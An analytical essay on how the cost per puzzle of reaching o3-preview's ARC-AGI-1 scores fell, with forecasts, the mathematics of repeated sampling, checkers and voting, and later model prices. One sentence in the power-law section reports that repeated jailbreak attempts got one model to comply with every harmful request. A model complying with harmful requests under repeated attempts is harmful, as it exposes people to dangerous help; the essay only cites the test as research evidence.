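The high-compute run was also a more expensive way to solve grid puzzles than paying people, at every price in the table. People charge perhaps $20 at most, and the lowest estimate for the run is $456. Even if OpenAI spent only a third of that, the run would still have cost several times what people charge.

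The low-compute run costs $201 per puzzle at o1-pro's price, far more than a person charges, but only $2.68 at o3's price after the cut, which is less than the $5 that ARC Prize says it paid people. The run scored 75.7%, so whether most of o3-preview's ability was already affordable in December 2024 depends on a price that nobody knows. The $2.68 figure is probably too low, because it uses the price of a smaller model that had six months of further work. At the current estimate of $27, a modest fall in price would have made the model competitive.

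If costs fall fourfold a year, as Ord expected, a tenfold error in the estimated cost changes the forecast date by 20 months at most. At that rate, $4,560 takes about five years to fall to $5, and $34,200 takes a little over six.

Any error in the estimated cost of o3's high-compute run changes the measured fall in prices by the same factor. The 390-fold fall from this run to GPT-5.2 Pro a year later assumes that the run cost about $4,500 per puzzle. The fall would be nearly 3,000-fold using ARC Prize's March 2025 estimate, but only about 39-fold using o3's price after the June cut.

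## What theory and sampling experiments say about rising costs

The high-compute run used about 170 times as many tokens as the low-compute run for a small gain. If every further gain multiplies the cost like this, cheaper tokens only delay the point at which nobody will pay. Ord argued from the shape of performance charts that costs do multiply this way, so the argument does not depend on which token price is right for December 2024.

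### Ord's argument from the charts

When OpenAI introduced o1, it published a chart showing that the model's accuracy in a mathematics competition rose steadily as it used more computation per question. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, so each step to the right multiplied the computation. In the essay that Forethought published in January 2025, Ord warned that a straight line on such a "log-x chart" is less impressive than it looks. If a model scores 40% for $1 per question and 50% for $10, and the line stays straight, 60% costs $100 and 70% costs $1,000.

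Costs often rise this way under brute force, when a system repeats one simple method until it happens to work. Ord compared the o1 chart with results from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which let models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times. Its curves were also nearly straight on a log-x chart between scores of about 20% and 80%, so the o1 chart could not show whether o1 did better than brute force. Ord guessed that it did, because otherwise OpenAI would probably not have needed so long to develop it.

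Ord wrote that a new model might make progress by reaching every score at, say, a third of the old cost, which would move its whole curve on such a chart to the left. He thought the step from o1-preview to the full o1 looked like this. He did not rate this kind of progress highly, because the next gain still costs the same multiple as before.

A steeper slope would be better, because it makes that multiple smaller. Ord gives the example of game-playing programs, the simplest of which examine every possible sequence of moves. Alpha-beta pruning skips sequences that cannot affect the choice. The cost still grows exponentially with how far ahead the program looks, but pruning halves the exponent. Ord also pointed to a chart from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, on which people's results in machine-learning research rose more steeply with time than those of any language model.

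A new model could also have a higher plateau, the score at which its curve levels off. If the old model levels off at 40% and the new one at 80%, the new one can do things that the old one could not do with any amount of compute.

The o3-preview results could not show which of these had happened, because nobody had tested o1 and o3-preview at the same cost. By Ord's reckoning, the low-compute run used more than ten times the inference compute of o1 at its low setting, and the high-compute run more than a thousand times. The higher scores might have come from a better curve or from a point further along the old one. (The large gain with only six samples points to a better curve.)

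### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that one sample solves a particular puzzle. If the samples are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 3% chance of solving a puzzle on each independent attempt, it has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred. The average of this probability across a benchmark is called coverage, or pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

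Now suppose a model attempts 100 puzzles. Each sample has a 30% chance of solving any of 30 easy puzzles, a 3% chance for any of 30 medium ones and a 0.3% chance for any of 30 hard ones. The model never solves the other 10. The table shows the average number of puzzles with at least one correct sample.

| Samples per puzzle | Easy (30) | Medium (30) | Hard (30) | Impossible (10) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
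| 1 | 9.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 29.2 | 7.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 37.9 |
| 100 | 30.0 | 28.6 | 7.8 | 0 | 66.4 |
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.5 | 0 | 88.5 |
| 10,000 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 90.0 |

The first two tenfold increases in samples each add about 28 solved puzzles and the third adds 22, so these totals lie close to a straight line when samples are plotted on a log scale. The fourth adds only 1.5, because by then the model has solved nearly every puzzle it has any chance of solving. No single difficulty group follows a straight line. The model has solved nearly all the easy puzzles after about ten samples, when it starts to solve the medium ones, and after a hundred most of the gains come from the hard ones. The total looks straight because the puzzles' difficulty is spread evenly over factors of ten.

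A benchmark's average score is therefore a poor guide to how much extra samples will help. The average p in this example is 10%, and if every puzzle had that chance, ten samples would give 65% coverage instead of 38%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging p first can overstate coverage but not understate it. In a measured case from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, 27% of the time on average. Ten samples would reach 96% coverage if the problems were all equally hard, but the true figure is 61% because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

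### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. On SWE-bench Lite, where models fix real software bugs, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one sample and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt.

Some of the largest increases came from very weak models. Pythia-160M, tiny by current standards, rose from 0.27% to 57% on MATH after 10,000 samples. Some of that gain may be luck, since only the final answer counted and 10,000 guesses will hit many short numerical answers. When the team read 105 correct solutions by a larger model to easier problems, over 90% had valid reasoning. On a set of competitive programming problems, where guessing is nearly useless, all eight Pythia models scored zero after 10,000 samples.

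The team also compared models of different sizes from the same family. On a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, their curves had similar slopes but different starting points, so the better model's curve looked like the weaker one's shifted to the left. Every model in the family needed about the same multiple of samples to get from one level of coverage to another. Ord rated this kind of progress lowest.

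### Why the curves follow power laws

Coverage on many of these benchmarks approached 100% more slowly than the formula for a single problem might suggest. The chance that all k samples fail on one problem shrinks exponentially with k, but the unsolved share of a benchmark often shrinks only as a power law, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest problems. They confirmed that the exponential rule held for each of 128 MATH problems separately. The average did not follow that rule because a few problems had such small values of p that they stayed unsolved long after the rest. They proved that, under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the number of problems with p near zero follows a power law. Their explanation is supported by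 an exception in tests that repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful requests. One model complied with every request within the sampling budget. It had no tail of very hard cases, and its curve approached 100% faster than any power law.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law in a form that is easy to convert to cost. When the number of samples k is large, the unsolved share is a constant times k^(−b), so halving it always takes the same multiple of samples, 2^(1/b), which is 2 when b = 1. o3-preview's unsolved share roughly halved between the two runs, which corresponds to b of about 0.13. If the law held from there, the next halving would take about 210 times as many samples and cost nearly $1 million per puzzle at ARC Prize's current price. A straight line through the same two points would reach 100% at about the same number of samples, and two points aren't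 enough to show which curve is right.

A curve like this can look like a plateau when it is still rising. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the usual pattern, in which each new problem often takes exponentially more computation once the easy ones are solved, so performance levels off at any budget people can afford. A larger budget would help with those harder problems, but not with the ten impossible puzzles in the table.

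Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, found that training can change the slope itself in a mathematical model simple enough to solve exactly. Some problems in the model are inherently noisier than others, and more training data made the repeated-sampling curve steeper until the slope reached a limit set by the noisy problems. Further training still reduced failures but did not change the slope. Levi found similar behaviour in small tests on image labels and school mathematics. These results give some support to Ord's steeper slope, but the model is far simpler than a language model, and the curves that Brown and colleagues measured mostly ran parallel.

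### Votes and checkers

A puzzle counts toward coverage if any sample is right, but a majority vote can still select a wrong answer. Suppose 30% of a model's samples on a puzzle are right, 40% give the same wrong answer and the rest are scattered among other wrong answers. With ten samples, the chance that at least one is right is 97%. With a thousand, the most common wrong answer gets about 400 votes and the right answer about 300, so the vote is almost certain to be wrong, whereas a single sample would be right 30% of the time.

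In the table's example, if the same mistake appears in 5% of the samples on each medium and hard puzzle, voting with many samples solves only the 30 easy puzzles, while coverage still rises to 90. Brown and colleagues found a similar gap in practice. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The methods they tried for choosing an answer, voting and a separate scoring model, improved by less than one percentage point at most, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

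A perfect checker closes the gap. Software that checks formal mathematical proofs accepts only valid ones, so the system can keep sampling until a proof passes, and its score equals its coverage. Most checkers are less reliable, and Iyengar's formula shows what that costs. Suppose a checker accepts a right answer with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, and the system submits one of the accepted answers at random. As the number of samples grows, its chance of being right approaches

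tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

More samples cannot raise this limit, because they add wrong answers that pass the check along with right ones. If the checker in the table's example accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones, the limit is 98% for an easy puzzle, 76% for a medium one and 23% for a hard one. The total reaches 57 puzzles with a hundred samples and levels off at about 59 instead of 90.

An answer that passes an imperfect checker is most likely to be wrong on hard problems, because they produce many wrong answers for each right one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a version of this result, showing that the more samples a problem needs before one passes, the more likely that sample is to be wrong. Adding more checkers helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics set were accepted by at least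 six of eight language models acting as judges.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested repeated sampling on simple programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find out which programs really worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. For some of these models, the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of samples could have let them match it. When wrong answers also carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if the attempts cost nothing.

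ARC puzzles fall somewhere in between, because a program may fit all the example pairs and still follow the wrong rule. Examples can still be a very good filter. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models write three programs for each of 100 programming problems. At least one program was right in 457 of the 500 cases. Picking the program that passed the most public examples gave 453 correct submissions. Asking the same model to judge gave only 376, partly because the judge often returned no choice.

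### Longer reasoning or more samples

Taking more samples increases the number of attempts, k, without changing the probability that each one succeeds, p. Longer reasoning can raise p, and for some problems no practical number of short attempts can substitute for longer reasoning.

In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) constructed such a problem. The model sees a list of links that form two separate paths and has to say which of two endpoints is connected to a given starting point. If its chain of reasoning is too short to trace enough of the path, the model can only guess, and a vote among a thousand such guesses is right half the time, the same as a single guess. On a more complicated network with side routes, the number of short attempts needed grows exponentially with the size of the network. The proofs rest on a simplified account of how models follow links, but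 experiments with an open reasoning model showed the same pattern, with a large increase in samples needed to offset a small cut in reasoning length.

The evidence from ordinary benchmarks is mixed. *L1* (2025), which trained models to control the length of their reasoning, found that voting was almost always worse than longer reasoning for the same number of tokens. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) similarly found that on tasks with many dependent steps, voting improved a model only slightly, while reasoning improved it a great deal. But *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that with a budget of 16,000 tokens, several parallel chains were about 22% more accurate than one chain that the researchers had repeatedly prompted to keep going.

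The way the researchers lengthened the reasoning may explain much of the disagreement. A model trained to reason at length can use the extra steps to improve its answer, while a model prompted to keep reasoning after it has finished may replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The task also matters, because separate attempts cannot divide a long calculation between them. The two o3-preview runs differed only in the number of attempts, so their steep cost provides little evidence about the returns to longer reasoning.

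### From rising costs to an economic ceiling

Exponentially rising costs imply an economic ceiling for a single model when each answer has a fixed value. Suppose each sample in the table's example costs one cent, the buyer has a perfect checker, and a solved puzzle is worth $5. Going from 10 samples per puzzle to 100 takes 9,000 more samples and solves about 28 more puzzles, at roughly $3.20 per additional puzzle. Going from 100 to 1,000 costs about $41 per additional puzzle. The buyer stops at around 100 samples per puzzle, with about 66 puzzles solved, although the model could solve 90.

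If samples become ten times cheaper, the step to 1,000 samples costs about $4 per additional puzzle, which the buyer accepts, but the step to 10,000 still costs about $600. The number of samples worth buying rises but is still limited. However, even if costs rise exponentially with the score, the score can improve steadily if prices fall exponentially over time, because each tenfold fall makes a further gain affordable.

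*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) values a correct answer at the price of getting it from a human expert. It compares that price with the model's expected cost per correct answer, which is the cost of one attempt divided by p, the probability that the attempt is correct. This assumes the buyer can recognise a correct answer. By this measure, voting among three or four samples saved no money on any of the six benchmarks, even where it might have improved accuracy. The test excluded specialised reasoning models, so the result may not carry over to systems like o3-preview.

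The argument for a ceiling weakens if p, the chance that a single sample is correct, can change. To have a 90% chance of at least one right answer, a model needs about 2.3/p samples, which is about 2,300 at p = 0.1%, 230 at 1%, and 22 at 10%. An improvement from 0.1% to 1% would barely show in a model's single-attempt score on that problem, but it would cut the number of samples needed by 90%. If a new model multiplied p by about ten on every puzzle in the table, it would solve as many puzzles with 100 samples as the old one did with 1,000.

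On a chart, this is a shift to the left, which Ord considered modest progress. That is a fair judgement of an algorithm, since the cost still grows exponentially, but it understates the benefit to a buyer. Two tenfold shifts cut the price of an answer from $1,000 to $10, and a buyer who needs only that answer does not care what the next ten points would cost. A higher p also helps in ways that more samples from the old model cannot. It can make the right answer the most common one, so that voting works, and it raises the limit that an imperfect checker imposes.

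A better model may cost more per sample, so whether a buyer gains depends on both its accuracy and its price. In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that five attempts by DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 77% of 60 problems with one attempt at 5 cents per problem, and 87% with three attempts and a round of judging at 18 cents. The stronger Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95% with one attempt at 10 cents. At Flash's off-peak rate, which is about half as much, its repeated attempts would cost slightly less than Opus but still be less accurate.

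Developers can also plan for sampling before they train a model. Roberts and colleagues fitted a joint formula for training and sampling to 106 small models. When they counted the compute used for repeated samples, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text than is standard under the usual rules, because each of its samples takes less compute. A cost curve measured on an existing model therefore does not show what a developer could achieve with a model designed for repeated sampling.

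Some evidence suggests that training raises p on most problems but lowers the plateau. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 samples. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve at all.

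In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-examined nine such models and found that almost none of the reported reversals were statistically secure. Some came from limits on answer length, which cut off the original models more often than the trained ones. With a longer limit and new problems, two small models showed a real reversal and two larger ones did not. Even in the small models, training helped with hard problems on average. The losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model settled on one wrong answer and kept repeating it. If the chance of solving such a problem in one attempt falls from 1% to 0.01%, the chance of solving it in 256 attempts drops from 92% to 2.5%. A buyer who can afford only a few samples would hardly notice this loss, because the original model rarely solved those problems in a few samples either. The buyer would also gain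 from the trained model's higher success rate on the other problems.

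## What later models cost at the same score

In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 89.0% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles for 2 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. Nineteen months earlier, o3-preview had scored 87.5% at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. By these figures, the price per puzzle fell by a factor of roughly 200,000. Even with the lowest estimate for o3-preview, $456, it fell by a factor of about 20,000.

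The price did not fall smoothly. The table shows the main steps, with the two o3-preview runs at the price ARC Prize uses today.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle | On sale at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $27 | No |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 | No |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 | Yes |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 | Yes |
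| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, preview | 87.5% | about $44, provisional | No |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.5% | $11.64 | Yes |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% | $0.02 | Yes |

(The table leaves out many models. Some of those that came out between December 2025 and July 2026 probably reached 88% for less than GPT-5.2 Pro did.)

### Eleven months without a seller

For most of 2025, no single model on sale matched either of o3-preview's scores. The released o3 scored 53% in April. By August, xAI's Grok 4 scored about 68% for roughly $1 per puzzle, and GPT-5 came close for half the price, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1, reached 72.8% in November. Later that month, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75%, about level with o3-preview's low-compute run. The first model on sale to beat the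 high-compute run came out in December.

Programs built around these models may have reached 75% sooner. In September 2025, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang each submitted a system that used a language model to propose solutions, test them and improve the best ones over many rounds. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* gives only their scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2, 29.4% and 26.0%. But Grok 4 had scored about 16% on that test, so both systems were well ahead of the models available then.

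The price of a fixed level of capability tends to move in jumps, because there is no price until a model on the market reaches that level, and a new model can then lower it a long way at once. In the summer of 2025, the cheap models fell short of the scores and the expensive one was not available to use, which seemed to support the view that prices fall slowly. By Christmas, customers could buy access to models that reached both scores.

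ARC Prize also tested a preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which reasons for much longer than Gemini 3 Pro, and it scored exactly 87.5%. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a LessWrong post, gives a presumed cost of $44.26 per puzzle. That figure has the same weakness as the estimates for o3-preview, because the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* describe a provisional cost based on Gemini 3 Pro's price.

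If the figure is roughly right, Deep Think cost about 90 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro for 12.5 more points. The two o3-preview runs had followed a similar pattern a year earlier. Prices had since fallen sharply across the whole range of scores, but gaining a dozen points near the top still multiplied the cost many times.

A comparison with o1 also shows the fall in prices. OpenAI sold o1, unlike o3-preview, so o1's costs are based on a real price. At its lowest setting, o1 scored 20.5% for 43 cents per puzzle. For a few cents more, GPT-5 scored 65.7% in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% in November. At its highest setting, o1 scored 35% for $1.31 per puzzle. By November 2025, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 48.5% for 3.1 cents, about a fortieth of the price.

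### Taking the 390-fold fall apart

When GPT-5.2 Pro came out in December 2025, ARC Prize compared its cost of $11.64 with the estimated $4,500 for o3-preview and announced a "~390X efficiency improvement in one year", as Willison reported. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, in the newsletter The Batch, also described the gain as computational efficiency. But both dollar figures are prices, and the number of tokens and the price per token moved in opposite directions.

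OpenAI charged $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, about twice the $80 that ARC Prize applies to o3-preview. At the $168 rate, GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 per puzzle buys at most 69,000 output tokens, and fewer if some of the money went to input tokens. o3-preview's high-compute run used 57 million tokens per puzzle, about 800 times as many. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, averaging 56,000 tokens per attempt, so GPT-5.2 Pro's bill covered little more than one such attempt.

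GPT-5.2 Pro may have produced more tokens than OpenAI billed, if its higher price covers several passes, as the prices of o1-pro and o3-pro may have done. In that case, comparing its price with that of the ordinary GPT-5.2 gives a rough idea of how many tokens went unbilled. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5.2 at $14 per million output tokens, a twelfth of the Pro price.

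| | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | GPT-5.2 Pro as billed | GPT-5.2 Pro if the price covers 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $80 | $168 | $14 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 57 million | 69,000 | 830,000 |
| Cost per puzzle | $4,560 | $11.64 | $11.64 |

In the last column, the model produces the equivalent of about 15 o3-preview samples, and the number of tokens falls about 70-fold instead of 800-fold. The rest of the saving comes from a lower price per token. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which column is more accurate. In both, most of the saving comes from using fewer tokens, because the new model needed only a few long attempts, or perhaps one, to reach the score that took the old model a thousand.

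Much of the 390-fold fall in cost may therefore reflect waste in the original run. OpenAI chose 1,024 samples, and nobody looked for the cheapest way to reach 87.5% with o3-preview. If 64 samples had been enough, the fall to $11.64 would be only about 24-fold.

In ARC Prize's report on its 2025 competition, Chollet, Knoop and their co-authors write that Gemini 3 Pro needed 96 tokens of reasoning on one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, while Deep Think used 138,000. o3's high-compute run multiplied this kind of waste by making a thousand attempts at every puzzle, even the easiest.

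The low-compute run is a better starting point because six samples leave less room for waste. It scored 75.7% at an estimated $27 per puzzle in December 2024. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at 49 cents per puzzle, about 54 times less. The estimate for o3-preview is still uncertain, and the fall would be about 400-fold at the highest token price and 5-fold at the lowest. But comparing o1 with Grok 4 Fast, which uses real prices for both models, gives a 42-fold fall over a similar period. A fall of around 50-fold in the first year, though still very fast, is therefore more plausible than one of 390-fold.

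### From $11.64 to two cents

Between GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, the price of scoring about 88% fell nearly 600-fold in less than eight months. Using fewer tokens cannot alone explain this second fall, so DeepSeek's tokens must have been far cheaper. At GPT-5.2 Pro's price, DeepSeek's 2 cents per task would buy about 120 tokens. An average answer in the harder public set has 235 cells, so that is too few to write out the grid, even with no reasoning.

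DeepSeek may have been selling access to its model at a loss, but anyone can download the model, so other companies can run it and measure their own costs.

Other developers also offered this performance cheaply. A revised version of GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, scored 90.7% the day before the DeepSeek result. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the GPT-5.6 models' cost per puzzle "negligible". ARC Prize's *Results* lists ARC-AGI-1 scores for 37 models or model families from June to November 2026. Thirty of them, from eleven companies, scored at least 87.5%. One of the thirty, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, matched o3-preview's score exactly. It has about 27 billion parameters, few enough to fit on a single data-centre chip.

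Spending more on reasoning also raises scores less than it used to. DeepSeek's model scored 84% at low effort, 87% at high and 89% at maximum. Ten of the 37 entries scored exactly 98.5%, which leaves little room for a thousand attempts to improve the score and suggests that all ten fail on the same last puzzle or two.

### How the forecasts did

In January 2025, Ord made a testable forecast that the cost per puzzle would fall by a factor of four each year, from $3,000 to the $3 a person would charge.

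| | At fourfold a year from $3,000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Price of about 88% in December 2025 | $750 | $11.64 |
| Price of about 88% in July 2026 | about $330 | $0.02 |
| Price falls below $3 | around 2030 | between December 2025 and July 2026 |

At the lower score, a model first cost less than a person in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% for 49 cents a puzzle. The date is less certain at the higher score. GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 is more than the $3 to $5 people charge for a single attempt, but less than the roughly $20 a buyer might pay for a very reliable human answer. The ordinary GPT-5.2 scored 86.2% in the same month as Pro. At $14 per million tokens, it would have needed more than 350,000 tokens per puzzle to cost $5, and even Deep Think used well under half that on the puzzle in the example above. So by the end of 2025, a model could probably score just below o3-preview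 for less than people charge.

Later models probably crossed 88% early in 2026. Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize* includes a 19 March copy of ARC Prize's leaderboard, which already lists newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

Ord's best guess was that AI would beat the score at human cost in less than six years, which was technically correct. But the reasoning behind that guess implied about five years, and it took at most nineteen months. That timing also makes it hard to defend Ord's statement in the Forethought essay that "we're talking years".

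The forecast was wrong partly because it assumed that better algorithms would bring a threefold gain each year. That rate was an estimate for training, and Ord warned that it might be too high or too low for inference. For these puzzles, it was much too low. The forecast also started from too high a cost, because Ord treated the $3,000 spent on one extravagant method as the going cost of the ability. If he had started from the low-compute run, the forecast would have needed a much smaller fall in cost.

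Ord was also unsure how much room remained for better algorithms, but guessed it was more than a factor of a thousand. The cost of the same score has since fallen by more than that, although cheaper chips, smaller profits and training aimed at the puzzles may account for some of the fall.

Chollet's expectation that the cost would fall dramatically within months and years was the better forecast, but it was much easier to get right because it gave no rate and covered almost any period. No model that the public could buy reached o3-preview's level within months. His advice to plan for competition with human work was more useful, and on these puzzles that competition ended within two years.

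Chollet and Ord also disagreed about how much the December result should change people's minds. Chollet wrote that "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Ord thought the data were only weak evidence and should not change views on AI progress much. He had good reasons at the time, since no one had tested o1 and o3-preview on the puzzles at the same cost. Later prices support Chollet's view, because cheap models would not have matched the high score so quickly if it had come mainly from brute force.

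### Practice on ARC puzzles

The price may also have fallen because developers trained their later models on puzzles like these. If so, it fell further on ARC-AGI-1 than it did for reasoning in general.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, found a sign of this in Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model receives each puzzle as digits, which people see on a screen as colours (3 is green and 6 is magenta). ARC Prize's test software mentions neither the benchmark nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". The model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training.

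A model could pick up the colour convention from the code and articles about ARC that are easy to find online, without knowing the answers to the puzzles. Chollet and colleagues could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped, but they argue that such exposure can distort results even if the test puzzles stay secret. A reasoning model can adapt what it has learned to somewhat different problems, and the hidden puzzles are much like the public ones. A developer can therefore overfit a model to the type of puzzle without seeing the test.

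Familiarity with ARC-style tasks should lower costs as well as raise scores. A model trained on the format does not need to use tokens to work out what the digits represent, and one trained on thousands of similar rules may try the right kind of rule first.

o3-preview had practised too, since OpenAI trained it on 300 of the public puzzles. Practice can explain the fall only to the extent that later models had more of it or made better use of it. They may well have. Chollet and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI all reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025, which gave each of them a reason to do well. A shortage of puzzles need not have held them back, because developers can generate artificial ones. The team that won ARC Prize's 2025 competition relied heavily on such puzzles.

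The semi-private puzzles may also have leaked. The March 2026 copy of the leaderboard lists about 120 systems and settings, most of them commercial models, and testing those models meant repeatedly sending the puzzles to their developers' servers. There is no direct evidence that any developer trained on the puzzles, but the set was much less private in 2026 than in 2024.

The 2-cent price is for a familiar kind of problem. An equally hard but unfamiliar problem could cost a buyer much more, or be too difficult for a cheap model. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. The best models scored close to 100% on both. A high score on ARC-AGI-1 alone is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will handle unfamiliar problems.

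### Systems built only for the puzzles

Small systems trained only on ARC puzzles can solve a sizeable share of them without any wider ability. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won ARC Prize's award for the best paper of 2025, has 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than an ordinary language model. It starts with a guess at the answer grid, revises it up to 16 times, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Another winner, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters and trains from scratch on each puzzle while solving it. It scored 20%, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a consumer graphics card.

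Systems like these can be very cheap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that trained for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The 67 cents covered the whole public evaluation set, or less than a fifth of a cent per puzzle. ARC Prize lists total costs of $40,000 for Greenblatt's GPT-4o system, which scored 43% in June 2024, and $2,900 for Berman's, which scored 53.6% in December 2024, two days before the o3-preview announcement. Those two scores are on the harder semi-private puzzles, so the comparison favors Vakde's network, but not by enough to explain the difference in cost.

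A system that cannot read a sentence can thus match the score GPT-4o reached with thousands of attempts, at almost no cost, so a low price on ARC-AGI-1 need not mean that general reasoning has become cheap. But these tiny systems have all levelled off at around 45%, about half of o3-preview's score. Training on this scale does not seem to be enough for the harder half of the puzzles, which only general language models have solved cheaply.

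ARC Prize's own competition rules out leaks to AI companies, because entries run without internet access on puzzles that the organisers never send to anyone. Entrants can still train for the format. The competition has used ARC-AGI-2 since 2025, when the winning entry scored 24% at 20 cents per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the next competition and that the best reached 91.25%. ARC Prize's stated computing budget for competition entries is $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

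One of the 2026 entries, described in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), shows where such savings come from. Frieder started with an open language model from Alibaba's Qwen series. To fit it onto four modest graphics chips, he removed some of its parts, stored most of the rest at very low precision and retrained it to recover the lost accuracy. A small model drafts text for the large one to check, which speeds up text generation. Several copies of the model independently write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard, within the twelve-hour limit. Frieder attributes the result to the combined effect of many choices.

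In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues judged that AI could reach the accuracy target on these puzzles through engineering alone, but that solving them efficiently still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". Eleven months later, four teams had met the target within the competition's computing limits. Frieder's methods were mostly refinements of known techniques, so engineering seems to have closed much of the efficiency gap too, at least for this kind of puzzle.

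## How fast prices fell across other benchmarks

ARC-AGI-1 might be a special case because its starting price came from a wasteful run and developers had reasons to practise on its puzzles. On other tests, researchers found that prices fell by anywhere from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. Most of that spread comes from differences in what they chose to price.

### Token prices at a fixed score

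In March 2025, Epoch AI published *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, which covers six benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and chat quality. Epoch took a score that a well-known model had reached, found the cheapest model at each later date that matched or beat it, and fitted a trend to the prices per token. For example, GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored higher at 12 cents per million. The price of reaching GPT-4's score fell 40-fold per year on the fitted trend.

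The price of matching other benchmark scores fell at rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. For GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the price fell from $2 to 7 cents in 19 months, which is near the slow end. The steepest trend, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, is based on only four models over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to 12 cents, or about 60-fold. The 900-fold rate extrapolates that trend to a full year, and no price actually fell that much within a year. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last.

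A few cheap models strongly influence these rates. Phi 4 sets the final price in nine of the 21 series. If it does better on tests than on ordinary work, as small models often do, those nine rates are too high.

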